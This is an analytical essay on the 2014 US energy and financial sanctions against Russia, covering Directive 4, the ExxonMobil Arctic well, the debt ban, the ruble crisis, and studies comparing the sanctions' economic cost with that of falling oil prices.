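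Sparing current sales also gave Moscow a reason not to retaliate. Russian companies kept selling gas to Europe. Nephew (2015), a former senior sanctions official at the State Department, notes in *Revisiting Oil Sanctions on Russia* that they could have stopped in order to punish Europe, but at their own expense.

The case for sparing current production depended on the oil market, which soon changed. By January 2015 oil cost less than $50 a barrel. In March Amos Hochstein, the State Department's energy envoy, still thought sanctions on current production were unlikely. He did not rule them out, however, because the markets "today are different than they were then," he told The Moscow Times (2015).

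### ExxonMobil's well in the Kara Sea

Exxon and Rosneft signed a $3.2 billion agreement in 2011 to explore for oil, including in the Kara Sea, north of Siberia. They began drilling their first well there, Universitetskaya-1, in early August 2014. Rosneft expected the work to take two months, according to SkyTruth's *Sanctions on Russia to Freeze ExxonMobil's Arctic Drilling Efforts* (2014). The new export controls did not stop the drilling, probably because the partners already had the equipment they needed.

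Directive 4 required Exxon to stop work on a well in the Russian Arctic. OFAC's wind-down license ran until 26 September and allowed only the work needed to end the project. Exxon asked for more time and announced on 19 September that it had a further license. *Exxon Gets U.S. Sanctions Extension to Shut Russian Arctic Well* (2014) reports that the company attributed the Treasury's decision to the complexity of the well and the sensitivity of the Arctic environment.

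Accounts conflict on whether Exxon had stopped drilling. According to the same report, it had, and it needed the time to make the well safe. But a Rosneft vice president said on 20 September that work was going "according to plan" (Golubkova and Kiselyova, 2014, *Rosneft says Exxon Still Continues to Work With it in Arctic*). Three days later, Russia's deputy energy minister said that the partners were still drilling and would continue until 10 October (Reuters, 2014, *Russia's Rosneft, U.S. ExxonMobil continue drilling in Kara Sea till Oct 10*). If the minister was right, the extension let them keep almost exactly to their original schedule.

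On 27 September, the day after the first deadline, Rosneft announced that the well had struck oil. Igor Sechin named the field Pobeda, Russian for "victory." The Moscow Times' *Exxon and Russia's Rosneft Find Oil at Sanctions-Struck Arctic Deposit* (2014) cautioned that nobody yet knew whether the field held enough oil to be worth producing.

Exxon and Rosneft did not go on to drill a second well. The Moscow Times (2014), which interviewed Exxon's spokesman, reported that the company had abandoned nine of its ten joint projects with Rosneft by 30 September. An analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie later told the Society of Petroleum Engineers that Exxon had spent about $700 million on the first well that year.

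For three years Exxon kept its stake in the ventures but could not use it. In late 2017, after Congress tightened the sanctions and wrote them into law, the company decided to withdraw. ExxonMobil's annual report for that year records an after-tax loss of $0.2 billion from the withdrawal. Fox Business' *Exxon quits Russian joint ventures, cites U.S. and EU sanctions* called this an about-face, since Exxon had argued that the sanctions penalized American companies while foreign rivals kept working in Russia. Exxon stayed in Sakhalin-1, an older project off Russia's Pacific coast, until the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. S&P Global reported that the company began to leave on 1 March 2022.

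### Record output and stalled projects

Russian oil production kept rising. It averaged 11.16 million barrels a day in 2018, a post-Soviet record, up from 10.98 million in 2017 (Soldatkin, 2019, *Russia's 2018 Oil Output Tops Record*). The Moscow Times (2019) compares the 2018 average with the all-time high of 11.42 million in 1987, and reports that output reached 11.45 million in December 2018. The annual average rose again in 2019, to 11.25 million. Hart Energy credits the decade's growth to new fields and to new technology at old ones. Coote adds that the weak rouble lowered drilling costs, and that Russian oil taxes fell with the oil price, which protected the companies' profits.

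The record does not show that Directive 4 failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Commerce Department Expands Export Restrictions on Russia* (2014) stated that the Commerce Department's controls did not "target or interfere with the current supply of energy from Russia." Forecasters did not expect large-scale Arctic production before the mid-2020s, even without sanctions. But the record counts against the idea that Russia urgently needed Arctic and shale oil, because it could raise output without them for at least five years.

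The restricted projects stalled. The Wood Mackenzie analyst said in 2018 that all Arctic offshore exploration and a pilot project in the Bazhenov shale, a large formation in western Siberia, had been on hold since 2014. It is harder to say how much of this was due to sanctions, because oil prices were also low. Oil fell below $30 a barrel in January 2016 and traded between $40 and $65 in 2017. Coote suggests that the sanctions may have helped Moscow by delaying projects that were too expensive at those prices. That is plausible for some of the projects, but Rosneft still planned to return to the Kara Sea in 2019, so low prices were probably not the only obstacle. Exxon would have brought money and experience that Rosneft could not easily find elsewhere.

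### The unplanned effect on Yamal LNG

The sanctions made it harder to finance one of Russia's largest new gas projects, even though officials had tried not to affect gas. The project was Yamal LNG, a plant in the Russian Arctic that liquefies natural gas so that ships can carry it. Directive 4 did not cover the plant because it was a gas project, but the debt ban kept American lenders from giving its main owner, Novatek, and Novatek's subsidiaries the long-term loans that such a plant requires.

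Harrell describes the resulting financing problems as unintended, though some policymakers welcomed them. He also cites press reports of possible delays at Sakhalin II, another liquefied gas project. The problems delayed Yamal and led it to change lenders, but with Chinese investment it still shipped its first cargo in December 2017.

Here the designers had defined one restriction by type of project and another by borrower, and a single company was covered by one but not the other. Sparing gas projects would have required exempting them from the debt ban. The harm to Western interests was small because Europe's existing supplies continued, but the case shows that officials had little control over where even a narrow measure would take effect. Harrell also found that the energy sanctions caused complications officials had not expected for some small American and European suppliers, which had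 no business in Russia but sold parts to larger companies that did.

### A slow measure in a short crisis

Stalled projects count as a success if the measure was meant to leave Russia with less oil in the 2030s. Singh made a version of this argument in 2019, when he testified that the loss of Western energy technology and finance had deprived Russia of productive capacity. In the same testimony, he acknowledged Russia's record oil output in 2018. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns future output and the second current output, but the first is much harder to check.

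But the sanctions were also meant to punish Russia for a war that was only months old in September 2014. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2014) pointed out that the sanctions could end without much effect on oil companies' plans, because Arctic production was unlikely before 2025.

A distant loss can still matter today if the target expects it to be large and lasting. Suppose an Arctic field will be worth $10 billion when it starts producing in 2025. An owner who discounts future money by 10 percent a year would value it at about $3.5 billion in 2014. A one-year delay reduces that value by about $0.3 billion, whereas a permanent ban removes all of it. The pressure therefore depends heavily on how long the owner expects the ban to last. This is a problem for sanctions that governments promise to lift as soon as the target complies, because a target government that hopes to outlast them will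 count only the cost of a delay.

Slow pressure also gives the target time to adapt, as Nephew noted of the debt ban. Directive 4 did have one quick effect, forcing an American company out of a prized project within weeks, at considerable cost to the company. That was some evidence that Washington would accept losses of its own, and it may have made the threat of further sanctions more believable. But the directive did not reduce the oil income Russia was earning during the fighting.

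Only a measure against current exports could have done that. Nephew estimated in July 2015 that cutting Russia's oil exports by 10 to 20 percent would impose real costs on Russia, but less than the fall in oil prices already had. Russia might sell the oil to East Asia instead, or cut off Europe's gas. He advised against making such a cut the center of the campaign, but recommended that governments start planning one so that Moscow would take the possibility seriously. The United States did not ban imports of Russian crude until 8 March 2022, as Energy Analytics' *Energy Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* recounts, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

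## Setting the size of the pressure and measuring its effect on the Russian economy

Directive 4 did not touch the oil income Russia was earning in 2014, so any quick pressure had to come from the debt ban, and officials had to decide how much pressure they wanted. Calibration means choosing the size and target of a measure so that it imposes an intended cost and limits harm to others. Officials set the intended cost beforehand, but economists can only estimate the resulting cost afterwards, by comparing the actual economy with a hypothetical one that never faced sanctions. Even the intended cost is vague in the Russian case, since neither Singh nor Harrell puts a number on it.

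### Five principles and a refinancing estimate

In his House testimony, Singh (2019) recalled that officials began by writing down five principles. Sanctions on a large, integrated economy such as Russia's should be:

- powerful enough to show resolve and the capacity to impose overwhelming costs
- responsible, limiting contagion through the American and global financial systems
- targeted, so that they would not seem to punish civilians and strengthen Putin's story at home
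- calibrated, to improve the chance of acting together with allies
- staged, leaving room to escalate or de-escalate as Russia responded and officials learned from earlier steps

Singh used "calibrated" narrowly, to mean sized to what Europe would accept. The first three principles cover most of what the word usually means, and they can conflict. A sanction that demonstrates a capacity to impose overwhelming costs may also risk contagion, and the list includes no rule for weighing that demonstration against the risk.

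To apply the principles, officials looked for things that Russia needed in quantity, that American and European firms dominated, and that Russia could not easily replace. Borrowed money met all three criteria. Harrell's figures for the estimate behind the debt ban are more than $730 billion of external debt, with about $120 billion for companies to refinance in 2015. These figures come from press reports that appeared months after the ban began, so officials may have used different numbers in July. But Russia's central bank published a repayment schedule, and officials could have worked out something similar.

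The $120 billion was about 6 percent of Russia's annual output and a little under a quarter of its foreign currency reserves. Russia could pay that much, with some pain, but the total was a poor guide to who would struggle. Gurvich and Prilepskiy, in *The impact of financial sanctions on the Russian economy*, calculate that in July 2014 Russians held 15 percent more in foreign assets than they owed abroad. But the state and the central bank held $472 billion more than they owed, while companies outside finance owed $318 billion more than they held.

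Some of the debt was also less pressing than it looked. In a Moscow Times commentary, *State Firm Bailouts Are Killing Russia's Ruble*, the economist Sergei Guriev notes that Russian companies owed part of it to their own offshore owners, who would gladly roll it over. According to *The Price of War* (Mamonov and Pestova, 2023), debt to direct investors of this kind made up 35 percent of non-financial companies' foreign debt at the end of 2013, but only 2 percent of banks' foreign debt.

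### How lost loans became inflation

Before the sanctions, Russian banks and companies were borrowing about $1.20 abroad for every dollar of debt that came due. Gurvich and Prilepskiy estimate that the banks borrowed 56 cents per dollar due in the third quarter of 2014, 19 cents in the fourth quarter, and 5 cents by the spring of 2015. Other companies' borrowing fell less, to 60 cents early in 2015, and was back to 98 cents a few months later.

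Russian borrowers that could not roll over their dollar debts needed dollars to repay them, and many bought those dollars with rubles, which pushed the ruble down. The central bank sold reserves to slow the fall, spending more than $97 billion in 2014, and Harrell considers the sanctions a principal cause of that spending. In November the bank let the ruble float instead. According to Singh, the ruble lost nearly half its pre-sanctions value.

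A weaker ruble made imports more expensive. The International Monetary Fund's *Russian Federation 2015 Article IV Consultation* (2015) put inflation at 11.4 percent by the end of 2014 and forecast an average of 15.6 percent for 2015. The central bank raised interest rates to contain prices and support the ruble, which made borrowing expensive inside Russia too. Investment and consumer spending then fell. Russia caused some of the inflation itself by banning Western food in August 2014. Gurvich and Prilepskiy cite an estimate that the embargo added 1.2 percentage points to inflation in 2014 and 0.8 in 2015.

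The credit squeeze reached far beyond the SSI list. In the second half of 2014, Sberbank, VTB and Gazprombank repaid $11.2 billion of foreign bonds and syndicated loans (large loans that several banks make together), but the whole banking sector's foreign liabilities fell by $30.8 billion. Gurvich and Prilepskiy conclude that such indirect effects roughly tripled the direct loss of foreign capital. Lenders worried about further sanctions and how regulators would interpret the existing ones, and some avoided Russia altogether.

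Russians made up for part of the loss by keeping more of their own money at home. In the third quarter of 2014, Russian banks sold $29.9 billion of foreign assets ahead of large repayments due at the end of the year. Gurvich and Prilepskiy estimate that the sanctions would keep about $280 billion of foreign capital out of Russia from 2014 to 2017, but that this kind of adjustment would reduce the net loss to $160–170 billion.

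This cushion also helps reconcile two figures that seem to conflict. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Russia, external corporate debt* (2022) reports that banks and their corporate clients had to repay $150 billion in the twelve months after June 2014. Gurvich and Prilepskiy's tables show a net fall of only about $57 billion in bank debt and company loans over the same period. The first figure is probably gross, and many borrowers outside the banks were still replacing old loans with new ones.

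The designers expected the ban to strain the Russian budget, because companies that could not borrow abroad would ask the government for money. Companies did ask, but Russia earns dollars from oil and spends rubles, so a weaker ruble raised the ruble value of its oil taxes. Gurvich and Prilepskiy find that the sanctions slightly increased the government's real revenue in 2014 and 2015, when the budget most needed help, and reduced it by only 1 to 2 percent later. But these figures exclude spending. Public aid to banks came to about 2.4 percent of GDP by November 2015, according to *The consequences of the Western financial sanctions on the Russian economy*, an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW, so the budget probably still lost on balance.

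### The ruble crisis of December 2014

Russian borrowers had about $33 billion of foreign debt to repay in December 2014. Rosneft had to repay $7 billion of it on 21 December, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ruble Trouble* (2014), and could no longer borrow long-term in the West. It still had debt from its 2013 takeover of a rival, TNK-BP. In August it had asked the government for 1.5 trillion rubles from a national savings fund, more than half of what the fund held. It raised the request to 2 trillion in October, but the money was slow to come.

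On 11 December Rosneft sold 625 billion rubles (about $10 billion) of bonds inside Russia, equal to 70 percent of all the corporate bonds issued there that year. Although Rosneft was under sanctions, it paid 1.5 percentage points less interest than the Russian government did. The next day the central bank agreed to accept the bonds as collateral for three-year loans and scheduled an auction of about the same amount in such loans for 15 December. The buyers, allegedly the largest state banks, could therefore borrow their cash back from the central bank against the bonds. This meant the central bank could supply Rosneft with a huge sum of rubles at below-market rates, according to The Moscow Times commentary.

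Traders expected Rosneft to spend the rubles on dollars. Rosneft denied this on 15 December and said the money was for projects in Russia, but the ruble fell 10 percent that day. That night the central bank raised its main interest rate from 10.5 to 17 percent. The next day the ruble fell as much as another 20 percent, to 80.1 per dollar, its largest one-day move since Russia's 1998 financial crisis, according to *Russian Currency Collapse Accelerates Despite Central Bank Rate Hike* (Amos, 2014).

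In the World Economic Forum's *What caused the ruble to fall?* (2014), Guriev blames the ruble's fall over those two days on the Rosneft bailout rather than oil. He points out that the oil price was stable while the ruble and Russian shares lost 30 percent in 24 hours. He says the bailout reminded people of the early 1990s, when the central bank lent directly to companies and fueled inflation. Elvira Nabiullina, the central bank's governor, later agreed that the bond had added to pressure on the currency, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Head Blames Rosneft for Historic Ruble Crash* (2015).

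The sanctions still contributed to the panic, because without them Rosneft could probably have refinanced its $7 billion in London or New York and would not have needed the bond. But the way Russian officials arranged the rescue set off the panic, and nobody in Washington could have predicted that in July. If the government had lent Rosneft dollars from its reserves in the autumn, the same sanctions might have led to a slower and less frightening decline.

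Depositors began withdrawing their savings. The authorities doubled the deposit insurance limit, let banks value their foreign currency business at October's exchange rates, and told five large state companies to cut their net foreign assets back to October's level by March. In January the government put together a 1 trillion ruble bank rescue. The European Parliamentary Research Service says the banks were on "the brink of collapse," though it blames the recession, the devaluation and older weaknesses as well as the sanctions. The rescue worked, and by mid-2015 the IMF judged the banking system stable. Singh says a financial crisis was the one outcome the designers of the sanctions did not want, and Russia came fairly close to one.

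### Separating the sanctions from the fall in oil prices

The oil price halved within months of the debt ban, and both shocks left Russia short of dollars. Any estimate of the sanctions' effect has to separate the two. Comparing Russia with oil producers that faced no sanctions may not be enough to do this. Russia had a deeper recession than most of them, but Bruegel (2019), a Brussels think tank, suggests that this may be because Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states spent heavily to support their economies, while Russia kept a tighter budget.

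Gurvich and Prilepskiy used a model instead. They first estimated the capital flows Russia would normally have had, given its growth prospects, its debt repayments and the price of oil, and treated the gap between those and the actual flows as the effect of the sanctions. They left out the last quarter of 2014 because they thought its currency panic could not be modeled. Then they ran a model of the Russian economy four times, with oil at $100 or about $50 a barrel and with or without the sanctions.

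The sanctions left Russian GDP 2.4 percent lower by 2017 than it would otherwise have been. The fall in oil prices lowered it by 8.0 percent, or 3.3 times as much. If oil had been at $100 a barrel, the same sanctions would have lowered GDP by only 1.5 percent. The loss of capital in dollars was almost the same in both cases, but cheap oil and a weak ruble had shrunk the Russian economy in dollar terms, so the loss was larger relative to GDP.

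The sanctions' share of the damage depends on whether they are counted before or after the oil shock, and both orders are correct. In Gurvich and Prilepskiy's figures, the two shocks together cost Russia about 9.5 percent of GDP. The sanctions account for 1.5 points of that, or about a sixth, if they are counted first, and 2.4 points, or about a quarter, if they are counted second.

Singh's range is wider. He testified in 2019 that most credible estimates attributed 10 to 40 percent of Russia's contraction to the sanctions. A year earlier, *Statement by Daleep Singh* (Singh 2018) gave a Senate committee the same range in a footnote, but its main text attributed between half and two-thirds of the damage to oil and the rest to the sanctions, which would make the sanctions' share a third to a half. The 2019 testimony keeps the footnote but omits the main text's estimate.

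### Why the estimates differ

According to OSW, Russia's central bank calculated in August 2015 that the sanctions would cost 1.0 to 1.2 percent of GDP between mid-2014 and mid-2016, and that the sanctions and cheap oil together would cost 4.2 to 4.8 percent. The IMF estimated that year that sanctions and Russia's countersanctions might reduce GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent at first, and by up to 9 percent over the medium term if they lasted. In 2019, The Moscow Times reported a much smaller IMF estimate, that sanctions had slowed growth by 0.2 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018, while oil had slowed it by 0.65.

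Mamonov and Pestova used monthly data on eleven economic series. They used equations to predict each series from the recent values of all eleven, then examined the prediction errors. When Russia's borrowing costs rose unexpectedly while its foreign debt fell, they treated the surprise as a cut in the supply of foreign credit, since a fall in Russian demand for loans would have lowered both. They estimated that the financial sanctions cost Russia at most 0.8 percent of GDP in 2014 and 2015. A second method, based on how yields on Russia's dollar bonds moved around sanctions announcements, gave an estimate of 3.2 percent for all sanctions together.

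| Source | What it counts | Period | Loss from sanctions | Loss from oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurvich and Prilepskiy | Financial sanctions, with cheap oil | 2014–2017 | 2.4% of GDP | 8.0% of GDP |
| Russian central bank, in OSW | Sanctions | Mid-2014 to mid-2016 | 1.0–1.2% of GDP | Roughly 3–4% of GDP |
| IMF, 2015 | Sanctions and countersanctions | At first; medium term | 1–1.5%; up to 9% of GDP | No separate figure |
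| IMF, 2019, in The Moscow Times | Sanctions | 2014–2018 | 0.2 points of growth a year | 0.65 points a year |
| Mamonov and Pestova | Cut in foreign credit; all sanctions | 2014–2015 | At most 0.8%; up to 3.2% of GDP | No separate figure |
| Singh | Sanctions | 2015 recession | 10–40% of the contraction | The larger part |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The IMF's 9 percent covers many years of weaker investment and lost technology, and the IMF (2015) warned in its summary that such results were very uncertain. Gurvich and Prilepskiy complain that the IMF never said how long its "medium term" was. The Russian economy minister's figure from autumn 2014, $90 billion or 4.8 percent of GDP, was the amount that Russian borrowers would have to raise at home to replace foreign loans, not lost output.

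The estimated effect depends just as much on how the economy is assumed to have grown without sanctions. The IMF's *Russian Federation 2019 Article IV Consultation* (2019) compared actual growth with the IMF's own forecast from 2013. Growth had fallen short by more than 2 percentage points a year, but the IMF could use its models to attribute only about 1.1 points to sanctions, oil and the policy responses to them. The unexplained part of the shortfall is several times larger than the effect attributed to sanctions.

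The war in Ukraine would also have led foreign investors to pull back from Russia, even without sanctions. Gurvich and Prilepskiy cite a forecast, published before the debt ban, that uncertainty over Ukraine would reduce Russia's growth in 2014 by 1 percentage point. Their own method attributes any unexplained loss of capital after July 2014 to the sanctions, so it probably includes some capital lost because of the war. Mamonov and Pestova's credit shock probably includes some of the war's effect too.

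The 3.2 percent figure deserves the least weight of the short-term estimates. Mamonov and Pestova tested bond yields on several days around each announcement and chose the third day before it, when the statistical link was strong enough to use. On the day of the announcement, the link had the opposite sign. They suggest that news leaked early and that investors then felt relieved. This is plausible, but they saw the results before choosing which day to use. Their estimates for sanctions, oil and interest rates also add up to a 9.2 percent fall in industrial production, while the actual fall was 7.6 percent. They attribute the difference to government support, but they may also have overestimated one of the causes.

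Korhonen (2019) notes that Russia's statistics agency revised its figure for the 2015 fall in GDP by more than 1.5 percentage points between its first and final estimates. That revision is larger than most short-term estimates of the sanctions' effect. OSW put the fall at 3.7 percent in early 2016, and the figure was down to 2.3 percent by 2019. Singh's range of 10 to 40 percent of the fall would be 0.4 to 1.5 points of GDP on the old figure and 0.2 to 0.9 on the new one.

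The financial sanctions appear to have cost Russia around 1 percent of GDP in the first two years and perhaps twice that by 2017. The fall in oil prices appears to have done several times more damage. Prilepskiy's *Financial Sanctions* (2019) found that the effect of the sanctions eased in 2016 and 2017 as the economy adapted, then rose again in 2018 amid new American threats.

### What officials could have known in July 2014

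Singh told Congress that restricting foreign capital "proved even more potent than we anticipated," but later in the same testimony he said that the economic impact was "in line with our expectations." The statements are consistent if the first refers to how violently markets reacted and the second to the recession as a whole, but he does not explain the difference. Harrell similarly writes that costs in Russia were in many respects what policymakers expected, but also that the sanctions and cheap oil together put more pressure on the economy than they had expected.

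Officials could know a good deal about the parts of the sanctions they controlled, because they had the debts and repayment dates and chose what not to sanction. Singh says he was wary of banning Russian government bonds in 2014 because he could not predict the spillovers. Officials roughly achieved their aim of limiting harm to others. The harm to Europe stayed small, at 0.3 percent of GDP in 2014 and 0.4 percent in 2015, according to European figures Singh cites.

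Officials could know much less about the cost to Russia. On Gurvich and Prilepskiy's numbers, an official in July 2014 who correctly worked out the loss of capital to the listed companies, but expected oil to stay at $100 and ignored the effect on unlisted borrowers, would have predicted a loss of about 0.5 percent of GDP by 2017. Including unlisted borrowers triples the loss to 1.5 percent, and including the fall in oil prices raises it to 2.4 percent, nearly five times the prediction. This is a rough calculation, and a good official would have expected some spread to unlisted firms, as the Moscow Times did the day after the first listings. But nobody could have known how far it would spread, and some of the worst days in Russian markets followed presidential threats rather than new sanctions.

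Forecasts of a large effect were no more accurate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Economics Monthly* (2014) reported in May that, according to some forecasts, tougher sanctions could cause a sudden stop in foreign lending and shrink the economy by 4 percent or more that year. The sudden stop happened, but the economy still grew by 0.6 percent in 2014. The recession came a year later, mainly because of low oil prices.

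Singh's fifth principle, staging, is sensible when officials cannot predict the effect of a measure, because they can start small, watch what happens and adjust. In late 2014, he says, officials held back from a "knockout blow" when the oil price had made one possible. But they did not reduce the pressure either, although it had exceeded their expectations. They could have done so by lengthening the permitted tenor for banks from 30 days back to 90. According to Harrell, many American policymakers welcomed the extra pressure because Russia was still intervening in eastern Ukraine.

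## Whether the listed companies bore the cost

The sanctions may have cost Russia only about 1 percent of GDP at first, but that would have been a heavy loss for the small group of companies on the sanctions lists if they had borne all of it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, Keerati quotes Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary, as saying in 2016 that the aim was to "focus pressure on bad actors" and limit the harm to others. Economists have since used company accounts to compare the listed companies with the rest, but they disagree on whether the listed companies did worse or better.

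### Conflicting results from company accounts

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much the accounts of sanctioned firms changed after the sanctions, then subtracts the change at other firms over the same period. A shock that hits both groups equally, such as a fall in the ruble, cancels out. But the result measures only the difference between the groups, so if sanctioned firms lose 10 percent of their sales while other firms lose 30 percent, the sanctioned firms appear to have gained. Most of the studies also group blocked companies with SSI companies, so "sanctioned" here covers both.

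Ahn and Ludema's *The Sword and the Shield* (2017) found that sanctioned firms lost about a quarter of their revenue, half of their assets and a third of their staff compared with firms in the same country and narrowly defined industry. They were also 3 percentage points more likely to close. Firms under sectoral sanctions alone had losses of about the same size. The study used accounts from 2012 to 2016 for 80,902 firms: 545 that were on an American or European sanctions list or had ties to a sanctioned individual, 2,392 of their subsidiaries, and about 78,000 others from the same countries and industries.

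Keerati studied 8,596 firms operating in Russia with at least $50 million in assets, of which 650 were under sanctions. New foreign borrowing by the sanctioned firms almost completely stopped, as Washington intended. The main exception was Yamal LNG, which borrowed €9.3 billion and 9.8 billion yuan from two Chinese state banks in 2016. Sanctioned firms even borrowed less in dollars and euros outside the West, because that borrowing had mostly gone through large Russian banks, which had lost their own foreign funding. Yet the sanctioned firms' assets shrank 29 percent less than those of other firms in Russia.

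That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of assets, in which a coefficient of 0.287 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.33. Suppose two firms each start with $100 million in assets, and the unsanctioned one ends with $60 million because the ruble has collapsed. On Keerati's estimate, the sanctioned one would end with about $80 million, having lost a fifth of its assets in dollars but still a third larger than the other firm.

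Nigmatulina's *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost* (2022) used a much larger sample of more than 600,000 Russian firms. Sanctioned firms gained 35 percent more capital and 21 percent more revenue than unsanctioned firms. In a 2023 revision, Nigmatulina raised the capital figure to 38 percent and reported that state-owned firms had gained the most.

Gaur, Settles and Väätänen found that sanctioned firms lost some revenue and staff at first, but were no worse off than other firms two years later. According to the University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked*, they followed 180 sanctioned firms and hundreds of their subsidiaries from 2011 to 2020 and compared them with more than 36,000 other firms. In the Journal of Management Studies' *Do Economic Sanctions Work?*, they attribute the recovery to government credit, new supply chains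 and reorganized subsidiaries.

*The Impact of Foreign Sanctions on Firm Performance in Russia* (Huynh, Hoang and Ongena, 2022) compares the performance of 788 non-financial companies traded on Russian stock exchanges with the number of sanctions in force against Russia each year from 2000 to 2019. In years with more sanctions, companies outside the energy sector earned less, invested less and paid more for capital. The sanctions had no measurable effect on energy companies or on firms with ties to oligarchs close to Putin.

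| Study | Firms | Years | Finding on sanctioned firms, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Ludema | 80,902 in 77 countries | 2012–2016 | Lost a quarter of revenue, half of assets and a third of staff |
| Keerati | 8,596 in Russia | 2011 to at least 2018 | Shrank 29% less |
| Nigmatulina | Over 600,000 in Russia | 2012–2020 | Gained 35% more capital and 21% more revenue |
| Gaur and colleagues | Over 36,000 in Russia | 2011–2020 | Modest losses, gone after two years |
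| Huynh and colleagues | 788 on Russian exchanges | 2000–2019 | No separate estimate |

### Why the studies disagree

Only about three-quarters of the firms in Ahn and Ludema's sample were in Russia, according to the talk slides *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn 2022). Nigmatulina thinks this explains the negative effect they found, because it combines the effect on Russian firms with the effect on foreign firms owned by Russians whose assets the West had frozen. A company in Cyprus whose owner is blocked can lose its bank accounts overnight, and the Russian state has little reason to rescue it. Ahn and Ludema's figures partly fit this explanation, since firms with ties to sanctioned individuals had the largest losses. But sectoral sanctions were aimed mainly at large companies in Russia, and the firms under them still lost about a quarter of their revenue. Foreign subsidiaries may account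 for some of that loss, but how much is unclear.

Keerati's slightly different explanation is that Ahn and Ludema compared sanctioned Russian firms with a group that included foreign ones. This is probably not the reason, because Ahn and Ludema's regressions compare firms only within the same country.

The studies also count different sanctions. Ahn and Ludema include firms whose only link to sanctions was a sanctioned manager, director or major shareholder. Keerati counts companies that OFAC had blocked or placed under the three debt directives, along with their majority-owned subsidiaries, and leaves out those under Directive 4 alone. Huynh and colleagues assign every firm in Russia the same number of sanctions in a given year rather than using lists of companies, so their count cannot show what happened to the firms OFAC named. When they compare firms before and after 2014, they treat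 energy companies as the unaffected group, although Rosneft and Novatek were on the SSI list. Their results are better evidence of which industries suffered than of whether the listed companies did.

Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. Ahn and Ludema's data end in 2016, so they mostly cover the first two years, when Gaur and colleagues also found losses. In Keerati's data, the advantage of sanctioned firms grew gradually. An early loss followed by recovery would reconcile some of these findings, but a loss of half a firm's assets is too large to fit easily with the other studies.

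The comparison firms may have suffered from the sanctions too. In Ahn and Ludema's regressions, firms that the West had blocked by name lost no measurable revenue or assets, although blocking is far harsher than a debt ban. Ahn and Ludema suggest that foreign companies may have avoided whole industries, such as arms making, which would also have hurt the blocked firms' competitors.

Keerati's study is the most useful of the five for judging the debt ban, because it covers only firms in Russia and measures their borrowing. But its main estimate of 29 percent is uncertain. It falls to about 23 percent after adjusting for differences in size and industry, and to about 16 percent after correcting for the possibility that sanctioned firms were already growing faster before 2014. That possibility is hard to rule out with only three earlier years of accounts. Keerati also assumes that firms did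 not prepare for sanctions, but the 2025 journal version of Huynh and colleagues' study, *The impact of foreign sanctions on firm performance in Russia*, reports unusual stockpiling and share buybacks in the years just before the conflicts.

A bigger problem is that only 36 of the 650 sanctioned firms had borrowed in the markets of the sanctioning countries. The others had no such loans to lose, so the average is a poor guide to Rosneft or VTB. Sanctioned firms that had borrowed abroad did about 9 percent worse than those that had not, but the difference is not statistically significant. Size is also an imperfect measure of how well a company is doing. Sanctioned companies outside banking borrowed more at home, but their return on assets fell relative to that of other firms.

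All three studies that compare sanctioned firms with others inside Russia find that the sanctioned firms had done at least as well after a few years, and two find that they had done better. The firms that borrowed most abroad may still have had substantial losses.

### How the state protected sanctioned firms

A company that loses its foreign lenders can keep its size only if it replaces the money from domestic sources. Nigmatulina looked for that money in records of subsidies, government contracts and loans. After the sanctions, government contracts and total credit increased for both private and state-owned targets, and subsidies increased for the state-owned ones. Nigmatulina concludes that this support more than offset the harm from the sanctions.

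Ahn and Ludema cite two cases in which the help was public. In April 2014, about a month after the United States blocked Bank Rossiya, the Russian government gave the bank the sole contract to service the country's $36 billion wholesale electricity market. VTB later asked for $5.4 billion in state aid to offset its losses from sanctions.

They also modeled when a government will protect a firm. In the model, a firm makes its goods from domestic and foreign inputs, and sanctions raise its costs by taking away some of the foreign ones. The government wants part of the output and offers the firm a contract. If the output matters so much that the government would take over the firm if it refused, the firm has no bargaining power. The government then takes the profits in good times and covers the losses in bad ones, so it bears the cost of the sanctions. A less important firm keeps its profits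 and bears the cost itself.

To test the model, Ahn and Ludema listed 374 companies that Russian authorities had classed as important to national security, the economy or the financial system. Forty of them were under sanctions. These forty lost almost no revenue relative to their peers, and about half the share of assets and staff that other sanctioned firms lost. State ownership made no measurable difference once Ahn and Ludema accounted for whether a company was on the list, which is hard to reconcile with Nigmatulina's finding that state-owned firms gained the most.

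According to Nigmatulina, the protected firms already had too much capital, in the sense that an extra ruble invested in them earned less than it would have elsewhere. Giving them more capital lowered Russia's overall productivity by up to 1 percent.

### How credit moved to the largest borrowers

Keerati thinks ordinary bank lending could have produced most of this result without orders from the Kremlin. Suppose a listed oil company has borrowed the equivalent of 60 billion rubles abroad at 5 percent interest, and Russian banks have lent 100 billion to smaller, unlisted firms at 10 percent. The debt ban forces the oil company to borrow at home. The extra demand raises the domestic rate to 12 percent, and savers deposit another 10 billion in response, which gives the banks 110 billion to lend. At 12 percent the oil company wants only 50 billion, and the banks lend it the full amount because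 they consider it safe. That leaves 60 billion for the unlisted firms, whose borrowing has fallen by 40 percent, compared with 17 percent for the oil company.

The oil company's interest rate has risen from 5 percent to 12, while the smaller firms' rate has risen by only 2 points. If interest rates alone decided who got loans, the oil company would cut back more. The smaller firms therefore shrink more only if banks turn away some that are willing to pay 12 percent. Banks have a reason to do so, because borrowers who still want loans at high rates tend to be riskier. In Keerati's model, an unlisted firm shrinks more than a listed one if this tightening of credit outweighs the listed firm's loss of cheap foreign loans.

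The banks described something similar in their 2014 reports. Sberbank wrote that much of the demand for new loans came from the largest Russian companies, unlike in earlier periods. Gazprombank gave priority to companies "most resistant to economic recession" and to projects with government backing. Depositors and investors also moved money toward the sanctioned banks, which were mostly large and state-owned. Keerati finds that companies that borrowed from sanctioned banks shrank about 10 percent less than those that used other banks.

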